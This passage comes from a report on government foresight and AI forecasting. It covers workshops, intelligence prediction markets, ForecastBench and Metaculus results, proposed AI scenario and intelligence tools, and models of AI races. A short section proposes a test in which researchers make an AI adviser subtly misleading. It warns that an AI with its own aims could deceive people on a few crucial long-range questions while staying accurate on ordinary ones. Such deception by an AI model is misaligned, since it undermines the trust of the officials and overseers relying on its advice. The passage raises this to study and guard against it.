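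They sort their proposals into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Normally, a government would carry out the first kind and keep the second ready. They suggest that governments may have to proceed with both as soon as possible because the stakes are so high. This would be difficult because some of the bets conflict. In the stall scenario, a government should remove regulations that slow the adoption of AI, but in the precipice scenario it may have to agree with other countries to limit adoption. Choosing between these requires some view of how likely each scenario is, which was deliberately left out of the exercise.

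The choice of scenarios also shaped the conclusions. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, because the organisers wanted to examine neglected and extreme cases. That is a good reason to include them, but the participants' interest in international agreements on superintelligence is therefore not independent evidence that such agreements are urgent.

The participants also brought their own assumptions. Those who imagined the United States controlling the only superintelligence saw grave dangers, including nuclear war, but also debated its benefits. Those who imagined China controlling it identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. A similar workshop in Beijing might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

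Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not name any government decision that followed. Several participants said it was the first time people from such different fields had come together on these subjects, and bringing them together may have been the most useful result. An official who has spent a day thinking about a runaway AI system, and knows who to call about it, could respond faster to a real one, though only a real incident would show whether this is true.

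### Prediction markets for spies

Foresight units and workshops mostly avoid giving probabilities, but the American intelligence agencies have tried using them. Between 2008 and 2018, two government research agencies started a dozen forecasting projects, according to an article Horowitz co-wrote for the website Lawfare. One was the tournament that the Good Judgment Project took part in. Another experiment, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, let intelligence staff trade on a classified network.

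In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, say $1 or one point, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a $1 contract on a coup costs 40 cents and an analyst believes the chance is 60%, she expects to make 20 cents by buying it. Her purchase pushes up the price, so the price comes to reflect what the traders collectively believe. An official could check the price on any day for a current probability, without waiting for a new report.

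Few people seem to have studied whether these efforts changed decisions. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that US intelligence agencies made "negligible use" of the prediction market and the forecasting tournament in their reporting, which they call a puzzle given how well both had performed. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames bureaucracy for earlier failures to make such forecasting permanent. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports Tetlock's theory that the reason was that the tournaments had exposed how inaccurate experienced intelligence professionals were.

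The agencies may also have had better reasons to ignore the market. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes the claim that the market outperformed the agencies' ordinary reports. Those reports often express likelihood in words, so someone has to turn "probably" into a number before scoring them. A market price also comes without an explanation. A president who reads that the chance of a coup is 60% will want to know who is behind it and what would stop it.

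Some of the strongest claims for these methods come from people who helped develop them. Horowitz, for example, discloses that he was an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. His involvement is a reason to be careful with his view that the methods work, but it hardly undermines his finding that the agencies didn't use them.

Britain's version was Cosmic Bazaar, an online forecasting platform inspired by the American projects. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for British intelligence analysts, ran it. In 2022 Perry World House called Cosmic Bazaar a success and evidence that change was possible in the United States, where the National Intelligence Council was about to try crowd forecasting again. But the platform's results were not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been accurate or any minister had used it. Ingber's *Foreign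 powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* reports that Cosmic Bazaar has since closed, although its forecasting work may resume.

A forecast from Cosmic Bazaar may have changed an important decision, and the evidence may still be secret. But outsiders can see that neither government came to depend on its platform enough to keep it running without interruption. Closing the platform would have been harder if ministers had been asking for the forecasts every week.

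### Shared scientific assessments

Governments that disagree about what AI can do will struggle to agree on rules for it. One remedy is to ask scientists from many countries for a single account of the evidence. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention in 1992, though global emissions have continued to rise.

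For AI, the closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to it at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About a hundred experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what the risks are and which technical methods might reduce them. Its mandate is to summarise evidence, and it does not recommend particular policies.

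The UN General Assembly created a second body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They are to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and present it at a series of UN meetings on AI governance, the first in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, so it can't assess some of the dangers that most worried the people in Ottawa.

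Both bodies avoid making recommendations, which makes it easier for rival governments to accept their findings. But a government can accept all the findings and still do nothing. Neither body can demand a response from governments, as Finland's parliament can from its own. It is hard to name a decision that either body has clearly changed.

The Paris summit should have been a good opportunity for governments to discuss the first report, which was still new. Cass-Beggs and da Mota record that six weeks later, a participant in the Ottawa workshop remarked that the conversation seemed to have moved away from safety since Paris. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that delivering an assessment on time to the right people is not enough when their priorities are moving elsewhere.

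A shared assessment may take longer to affect decisions, and may do so indirectly. If American and Chinese officials ever negotiate limits on AI, they will need definitions and basic facts that neither side regards as the other's propaganda. Governments are unlikely to produce these quickly during a crisis.

### Why leaders don't act on warnings

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a classic article on military and political surprises, Betts (1978) argued that the worst intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of the leaders who receive the relevant facts, rather than from failures to find them. Betts wrote that those in charge "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", so it makes little sense to separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of policy. He still held this view decades later. A CIA review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence* quotes him as saying that failures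 happen more often "at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence".

Betts was also pessimistic about the usual remedies. Leaders don't have time for some of them, and others solve one problem but create another. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, leaders learn to discount what they say. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the accepted view, everyone knows that disagreeing is that person's job and can ignore the objections more comfortably.

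His argument seriously challenges the case for foresight, because it implies that more accurate forecasts would mostly improve the part of the system that already works best. But dismissing a correct warning can be reasonable. Suppose analysts warn a minister of an attack ten times and only the tenth warning is right. Ignoring that warning will look foolish in hindsight, but the minister had no way of knowing that it differed from the other nine. A record of the analysts' calibration could help her judge how seriously to take each new warning.

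The early months of COVID-19 are harder to explain this way, because the warning was official, public and specific. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Britain did not order a full lockdown until 23 March, 53 days later. In 2021, the independent panel that reviewed the global response described February 2020 as a lost month, in which many countries preferred to wait and see.

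In October 2016 the British government simulated a severe influenza outbreak in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient for one. It had not fixed all the weaknesses when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The official inquiry later found that Britain had also prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans centred on influenza and neglected other diseases. The exercise was too narrow in the same way, since it tested officials only against influenza.

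South Korea did better at first because it had changed its rules after an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015. The new rules let laboratories use new tests quickly in an emergency, and by late February 2020 the country was testing on a large scale. This may be discouraging for forecasters, because South Korea, like the AI companies that paused their work after a breach, had learned from harm it had already suffered. Still, its most useful step was deciding in advance what would happen in the next emergency, and a country can do that without suffering a disaster first.

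### Designing forecasts that people use

Advocates of forecasting reply that many of these efforts were badly designed for their intended users, and that forecasts nobody had asked for were unlikely to be used. They suggest choosing a specific user, timing the work to a real decision, forecasting the effects of the available options, and finding someone inside the institution to promote the work.

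The history of the foresight units gives this argument some support. Singapore's Centre copied the format of policy briefs because it knew who its readers were. Finland's committee shows why timing matters. Its reply tends to reach parliament when there is little time to debate it, but can still influence the next government's choice of theme because that decision comes soon afterwards. This does not prove that better design would have changed a particular policy. Neither country has compared similar decisions with and without these features, so the evidence is much weaker than that from the Good Judgment Project's randomised tests of accuracy.

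It is easy to make mistakes when forecasting the effects of each option. Suppose a minister is considering a law to protect power companies from AI-assisted hackers. A forecast of a 16% chance of a major attack next year isn't enough for her to decide whether to pass it. She needs two conditional forecasts: the chance of an attack if the law passes, and the chance if it doesn't. Months before she decides, forecasters see two ways the situation could develop.

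| | Threat stays low (80% likely) | Threat becomes severe (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of an attack without the law | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of an attack with the law | 5% | 40% |

The law reduces the danger in both cases. But an accurate forecaster would say that the chance of an attack is about 28% if the law passes and 13% if it does not. The law is much more likely to pass when the threat is severe, so its passage is evidence that the threat is severe. A minister who mistook this difference for the law's effect would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, and reject it.

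The minister could avoid this mistake by asking for the forecasts just before she decides, from people who know everything she knows about the threat. If it has become severe, they will tell her that the law cuts the risk from 60% to 40%. This is a good reason to tie a forecast to a particular decision and date. The forecasters would also need access to her information, some of which may be secret. And only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because she will either pass the law or not.

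An internal champion can make sure that a forecast reaches decision-makers. Finland's parliamentary committee exists largely because two members of parliament with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo and Martti Tiuri, spent years winning over their colleagues. But relying on champions is risky because they retire, lose elections or move to other jobs. The committee outlasted its founders because parliament gave it a permanent place and regular duties.

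MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments agree on trigger points in advance, and some of the Ottawa participants wanted this too. A government that did so would depend less on someone paying attention. A minister could still break the commitment, but she would have to do so openly, and opponents could ask her why.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota included some proposals that are not politically possible today, because a shock can quickly change what voters and leaders will accept. Their examples are the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On this view, a foresight unit whose advice nobody takes may still be useful if it has a practical plan ready when a crisis makes leaders want one. Somebody has to pay for the unit and keep the plan up to date in the years before that happens.

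## Can AI systems supply the foresight?

Foresight from human experts is slow and expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 essay from a blog that follows forecasting closely, says that a team of superforecasters would need weeks and thousands of dollars to answer a new question. An AI system can attempt the same question in under an hour, so even a foresight unit as small as Singapore's could ask it hundreds of questions a week.

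Forethought's essay on tools for strategic awareness sketches three AI tools that such a unit might use: one to provide forecasts on request, one to simulate scenarios and one to investigate what powerful organisations are doing. Forethought thinks developers could build a basic version of each with current AI. Making the tools trustworthy is much harder, because people can check some of their answers within weeks but others only after years.

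### Forecasting on request

Forethought imagines a tool that lets people type in a question about the future, as they would in a web search, and get an answer as good as a superforecaster's. The illustration below uses invented numbers to show how the tool might handle Forethought's example question, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?"

The system first turns the question into several precise ones, and may ask the user which of them matter. These might include whether a British company will have one of the world's ten best AI models at the end of 2028, and what share of British firms will be using AI by then. Small details of wording can reverse the answer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the chance of a British model in the top ten could be very high or very low, depending on whether DeepMind counts as British.

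The tool then looks for base rates. Suppose it excludes DeepMind and finds that only one of 20 companies with similar ambitions outside the United States and China reached the top ten within two years. That suggests a starting estimate of 5%. Next it searches the news, official documents and, with permission, the user's own files. It might find that a British start-up has raised far more money than most of those 20 companies, and raise its estimate to 8%.

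Finally, it explains the answer in terms that suit the user. It might report that no British-owned company is likely to be in the top ten, but that the share of firms using AI will probably rise from 30% to 45%. It would also explain what these figures don't measure. For example, a health minister who wants to know whether hospitals will have good diagnostic software learns little from knowing who owns the best models. Forethought suggests that the tool should also warn users about subjects on which its record is weak.

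Some systems already follow most of these steps. Cassi, a British start-up, has one that writes sub-questions and search queries, gathers recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a tool called Autocast that forecasts almost any question a user types in. In a livestream described in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the host and Metaculus's director of product asked it how likely a war between the United States and China is, and how likely AI is to kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Autocast can give a probability for both, but nobody will be able to check the second forecast against the outcome for a very long time.

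Choosing the exact questions to forecast may be the weakest step, because it is hard to score. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) recommends replacing "Will 2027 be especially hot?" with whether a NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. The second question is much easier to settle, but 2027 could be dangerously hot and still rank second. An AI tool could therefore have an excellent forecasting record while regularly answering slightly different questions from the ones its users cared about.

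### How accurate are AI forecasters?

Language models are trained on text about past events, so a model that correctly "predicts" last year's election may only be repeating a result from its training data. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers are not yet known. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench collects new questions and outcomes every night and regularly gives forecasters a new set.

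Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and usually concern one-off events such as an election or a ceasefire. A computer generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and similar records. These "dataset" questions suit AI well, because a forecaster can do well on them by looking up a lot of data and calculating how often a number has risen or fallen before.

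When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every language model, and so did the median public forecast. About a year later, the median public forecast had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would close the 0.020 gap in about 15 months.

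That projection was roughly right. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

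"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". It means the difference between the scores was small enough to be luck, which can happen even when a real difference exists if there are too few questions to detect it. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw. The institute acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time, and it planned to recruit superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

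Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has been the most prominent critic of these results. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected that people were claiming parity based only on dataset questions. On market questions, the superforecasters still led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. That objection became much weaker within three months, when Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. Good Judgment's later *Not So Fast* complained that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. This complaint still stands, and only new human forecasts can answer it. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute itself concedes this point.

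A less familiar problem is that ForecastBench supplies the current market price with each market question, so a forecaster who copies it will do well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many of the 527 forecasters tested by August had improved on the price. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse and none had convincingly done better. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. The analysis had to allow for the number of forecasters, because if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still seem to beat it at the usual 5% threshold.

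This matters for forecasting on request, because people would most want forecasts on questions that have no market. If a minister asks how a new licensing rule would affect hospital software, the AI system has no price to copy. The systems' strong results on dataset questions are somewhat reassuring, since those questions have no market price either, but most of them are about familiar statistics.

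### Tournaments against people

The most publicised result of 2026 came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Entrants had to forecast, for example, whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best specialised forecasting systems are only about six months ahead of general chatbots.

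Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting start-up Preseen, reports that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. An AI system can therefore look up a base rate for nearly every part of a forecast, where a person would have to rely on judgement. But the agents still misapply probability at times, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

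The same article compares tournament wins to exhibition matches, and warns against treating them as proof that AI equals the best human forecasters. An AI system can revise every forecast every day, while most human entrants have other work to do. This helps a government that wants constant updates, but it is weak evidence of who would make the better forecast from the same information.

A separate Metaculus contest compares the two more carefully. Ten forecasters with excellent records, called Pros, answer the same questions as a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the Pros in each season. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

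| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the most recent one about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Having more bots didn't help by itself, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Many of the bots apparently added little information of their own.

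In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, so the near tie in summer 2026 was about on time or slightly early. The financial results are harder to interpret, because with so many traders, some will achieve extreme returns partly by luck. A co-founder of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. FutureSearch, which came fifth in the Cup, made a more ordinary 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

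People are already paying for these forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy. The start-up Mantic forecasts regulatory changes for a large American company and has worked for the British government. The best AI systems now almost certainly forecast events over the next few months about as well as the best human forecasters.

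### Questions with few precedents

The contests have mostly tested predictions of what will happen, but a government also needs to know what would happen if it acted. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted by Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi replied that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions. Its customers may have seen good evidence that the forecasts are reliable, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so, and the institute's new test was not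 due for some months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister about the effect of a law, as in the earlier example of attacks on power companies, where the law was most likely to pass when the threat was already severe. AI might be able to correct for this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately, then comparing cases that differ only in whether the law passed. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the economy is already weak, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a computer could forecast but no human team would.

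Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a real law, so the institute's researchers are testing such forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. They can save a game, change one decision and play on from that point many times to see how much difference it makes. Real politics is much more complicated, so good forecasts of Freeciv would not prove that an AI system understands real policies. But the researchers hope to learn how much less accurate a forecaster is at causal predictions than at simple ones, and the gap may be similar in real politics.

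Astral Codex Ten points out that AI forecasters, like human ones, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, the subject that matters most here. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts count the misses as one large mistake, because a single burst of progress caused them all, and expect forecasts to improve once progress returns to normal. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from what has happened before and adjust a little, is wrong for AI. People who reasoned from the effects of increasing computing power have done better.

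If the second group is right, AI forecasters' greatest strength won't help much. They are better than people at finding base rates, but Forethought notes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions. Telling an AI forecaster to expect rapid progress doesn't solve the problem because, according to the institute's experts, it then gives higher numbers for every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

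Feedback on long-range questions is also slow. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that short-term forecasters may even learn lessons that are wrong for long-range questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next month, but could be a bad one for the next 20 years. Unlike human forecasters, AI systems are also likely to be replaced before their long-range forecasts can be checked. If a model makes five-year forecasts today, the first results will arrive in 2031, by which time its developer will have replaced it several times. Its record may be a poor guide to the model that people are then using.

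### Automated scenario planning

A user of Forethought's scenario tool would describe a situation and a possible action, and the system would run hundreds of simulations of what might follow. For example, a minister could use it to explore what might happen if Britain required a licence to train the largest AI models.

The tool would first fill in the details, such as how large a model must be to need a licence and whether other countries adopt the same rule. The minister could fix each detail or leave it to vary. The tool would then identify the main actors, perhaps the government, several AI companies, their investors and the United States, and research them if necessary. Language models would play these actors and decide what each does next. Another model, the "game master", would judge the consequences and move the story to the next stage.

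After hundreds of runs, the system would search the results for patterns. It might report how often companies moved abroad, and find that this usually depended on whether the American government objected in the first six months. That finding could be more useful to the minister than the overall percentage, because she would know whom to call before announcing the law. She could then change one assumption and run everything again.

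This would be far cheaper than a workshop like the one in Ottawa, and a computer could play out all 30 combinations instead of only the five the workshop's organisers chose. However, it would not introduce officials to AI researchers.

The game master's judgement is the crucial weakness, as Forethought acknowledges. Suppose a company threatening to leave Britain has a 30% chance of doing so, but the game master estimates 70%. If the tool runs the scenario 500 times, the company will leave in about 70% of the runs, give or take four percentage points. More runs would narrow that margin but wouldn't bring the figure closer to 30%. A minister who sees "500 simulations" on a chart could easily take them for 500 separate pieces of evidence, when they all depend on one model's estimate.

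The tool's scenarios about 2030 can't be checked against events until then, but developers could run it on historical crises, compare its near-term results with forecasts, or ask experts whether its stories are believable. A good forecasting system could also give the game master better probabilities. None of this would fully show whether the tool captures how events unfold or only produces coherent stories.

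People also disagree about how much of this is possible now. Forethought considers a basic version easily achievable. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, expressed interest in automated scenario planning in its *Request for Proposals*, but was unsure whether AI could yet run a coherent wargame in real time. Part of the disagreement may be about what the tool is for. Mediocre stories may be enough to suggest possibilities the minister hadn't considered, but she would need much more than that before choosing a law because it did best in the simulations.

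### Working out what organisations are doing

Forethought's third tool, automated open-source intelligence, is about the present. Someone reading that a company plans to build a huge data centre in Britain could click the claim and get a page explaining why the company might have announced it.

To do this, the system would keep a database of facts and earlier conclusions about people and organisations. One program would connect the news story to that database and draw new conclusions, and another would reduce them to the most important points. In the data-centre example, the system might find that the company had announced similar projects in three other countries, had built only one and was negotiating with the British government over electricity prices. It could then offer several explanations, such as a serious plan, a bargaining tactic or an attempt to impress investors, with the evidence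 for each.

A language model may present these explanations too confidently, so Forethought suggests testing them with forecasts. If the company is serious, for example, it should apply for planning permission within six months. One such prediction proves little, but hundreds would gradually show which sorts of situation the system understands. Forethought would start with subjects where motives are fairly clear and the truth usually comes out, such as how companies behave around earnings announcements.

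The tool would be least reliable on the questions people most want it to answer, because the best evidence about an AI company's progress can be private, as METR's work inside Anthropic showed. Companies that know a machine is analysing their public statements would also have more reason to be careful about what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that the tool would still help, because analysts make such poor use of public information today, but it isn't confident of this.

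### Testing AI on the past

Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting for the results by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about what happened afterwards. For instance, a model trained on nothing written after 1996 could forecast the next 30 years, and researchers could check its answers immediately. They could also find out which forecasting methods work best over long periods. This experiment couldn't be run properly on human forecasters, because people can't forget what they know.

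Forecasting start-ups already do something similar over shorter periods. They give their systems a snapshot of past data, vary the instructions and see which version would have predicted events best. The main danger is leakage, in which information from after the cut-off date reaches the model. For example, a news article from March may contain a correction added in June. In Forethought's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden says even these short tests are surprisingly hard to run cleanly. One research team avoided leakage by letting its system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web.

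If researchers wrongly label a new document as old, they may expose the model to the answer. The opposite mistake does less harm, because the model only loses a little information. Finnveden suggests comparing several dating methods, such as checking whether a page appears in older copies of the web. He also proposes training models on documents in chronological order and saving a copy at each stage, which would give researchers a model for every date. Nobody knows whether training in this order would make the models worse, and a developer would have to choose it before starting a large training run.

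Going back a century would be harder still, because there may not be enough old text to train a capable model. Today's AI systems could write more text in the style of the period, but they were trained on later sources, so the text they write might contain information about later events.

Even with perfectly dated text, hindsight could still affect the test questions, because a person who writes them today knows which events turned out to matter. The question of whether the Soviet Union would break up by 1995 could itself have given someone in 1985 a hint, since few people were asking it then. Researchers could reduce this problem by using questions that people asked at the time, or by generating questions from old newspapers without looking at what happened next.

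The other problem is that developers can reuse the same past events until something seems to work. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good versions of a system on the same 100 old questions. If luck makes the Brier score on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 100 questions varies by about 0.015. The luckiest of 100 independent versions would then look about 0.04 better than it is, which is twice the gap that once separated GPT-4.5 from superforecasters. Real versions would resemble one another, so the error would be smaller, but developers still need a separate set of questions they use only once.

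### From better models to computing power, trust and truth

As AI takes over more research and programming, it could also build and improve these tools. Until about 2024, the main obstacle to such tools was that language models weren't good enough. In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought thinks that many useful tools could now work with existing models, but that too few people are willing to put serious effort into building them.

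Funding for that effort has been uneven. Coefficient Giving had planned to spend around $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, but in February 2026 it announced it was closing its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Start-ups have attracted paying customers for short-term forecasts.

If AI could do most of the work of developing forecasting systems, a shortage of programmers would matter less than a shortage of computing power. Somebody with a large enough budget could pay for thousands of automated researchers to design, test and improve these systems. The best tools might then belong to AI companies, governments and very rich funders, which raises the risk that these groups would use the tools to gain power over everyone else.

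Trust could also become a bottleneck, and an accurate record may not be enough to earn it. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted AI forecasters to provide explanations suited to each reader. But an explanation could make a forecast more convincing without being the model's real reason for it. Coefficient Giving suggested testing for this by changing the fact the model cites and seeing whether its answer changes. If a model cites a company's new funding as its main reason for an 8% forecast, removing the funding should lower the figure.

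The hardest bottleneck may be the lack of what Forethought calls ground truth, a reliable way of telling whether an answer is right. AI has become good at programming partly because code can be run to see if it works. Forecasts over a few months can similarly be checked against what happens. It is much less clear how to grade an argument about whether digital minds deserve rights, and if developers reward answers that people find satisfying, their systems may learn to be persuasive without being right.

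Human experts can judge such answers for a while, but their time becomes relatively expensive as machines do the rest of the work. AI judges would be cheaper, but somebody would have to check them, and small errors could grow as each system trains the next. Forethought places very long-range forecasts in between, because they have a definite right answer but it arrives too late to guide development.

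This is a reason to collect some kinds of data now. If developers later need examples of wise decisions, or records of how researchers changed their minds, people will have to produce them, and more computing power won't speed that up much.

### Why work on forecasting and strategic analysis?

Finnveden argues for making AI good at understanding the world (through forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy, for example) before it becomes too good at building new technologies (through programming, AI research and biological engineering). He fears that new technologies will cause accidents or help people make weapons, and suspects, though he isn't confident, that better understanding would reduce those dangers.

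AI developers may not achieve this order by default. An engineer usually finds out quickly whether a machine works, can often model it mathematically and can improve one part at a time. Someone analysing an arms race gets slow and ambiguous feedback, has to combine messy evidence from many subjects and must correct for political bias. The methods that improve programming may therefore do less for strategy. But the two skills overlap, because a system that understands AI research well enough to forecast it may also be better at doing it.

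Finnveden suggests improving AI forecasting with different methods depending on how far ahead the AI is forecasting. AI systems could write millions of questions about the next day's news, predict the answers and check their forecasts a day later, learning rules of thumb that nobody could put into words. Events one to twelve months away would provide fewer results to learn from, so developers would compare ways of reasoning and train the models to use the ones that worked best.

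Beyond a year there would be almost no results to learn from, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. Finnveden proposes using the medium-range questions to find out which kinds of argument deserve trust. People would need to understand the lessons, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly", so they could consider whether the same would hold over 20 years. A very long set of instructions that improved scores for no apparent reason would not allow this.

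He also wants a test in which some researchers make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as they can, while others try to notice. If people following its advice accepted terrible medium-range forecasts, they should assume that an AI system with its own aims could also fool them about the long term. This test seems particularly useful because a system could mislead people about a few important questions and still have a good average record, if it answered ordinary questions honestly.

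Demonstrations might have value even if later systems made them obsolete, because they could persuade governments and AI companies to prepare. Finnveden acknowledges the objection that human forecasting never caught on widely. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since people already measure AI by numerical scores and AI systems will have many other advantages over competing experts. The start-ups' customers are early evidence for this view, although a hedge fund that profits from a forecast has a much simpler reason to use it than a minister does.

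Finnveden also advises against building things that others will soon build better. In 2024 he recommended tests of AI forecasting and systems that generate questions automatically. Since then, companies have developed strong short-range forecasters, and some systems can write their own questions. By his standard, it is probably now more useful to work on things those companies' customers have less reason to buy, such as uncontaminated tests on past events, forecasts of rare events and ways of checking advice about the distant future.

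## Could better foresight make the risks worse?

Better foresight could do harm if people use accurate information to take greater risks or gain power over others, or if they act on wrong information. The danger researchers have studied most precisely is a race to build powerful AI, in which companies or countries cut corners because of what they know about each other.

### How knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous

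*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

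Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. That would give the laggard almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the laggard could only catch up by taking no precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

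If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't tell how close the laggard is, so it bases its safety level on its own capability. In a race between two bitter enemies, it sets that level at half its capability. The table compares the two situations when µ is 2.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
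|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.6 | 15% | 90% |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 70% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race safer when the gap between teams is large, but far more dangerous when a strong team discovers that another is just behind it. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. It falls to zero when teams don't even know their own, because the extra chance of winning from cutting precautions is then too small to justify the danger.

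Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that last situation, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. AI companies now test their own models constantly, so they can hardly return to that situation.

The result depends on the highest score always winning, however small the lead, and on strong enmity between the teams. With weaker enmity (e = 0.5) and µ = 1, the model gives a 56% chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both teams' capabilities, so openness is safer. The model also assumes that teams choose their safety levels once and can't negotiate or respond to each other.

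The model's most important assumption for foresight is that every team already knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. The model therefore covers only the effects of learning who is ahead. It leaves out forecasts that correct a company's belief about the danger, say from 2% to 20%, which is the kind of information that advocates of foresight most want companies to have.

### When openness makes a race safer

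Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the first state's chance of winning is

P(first state wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

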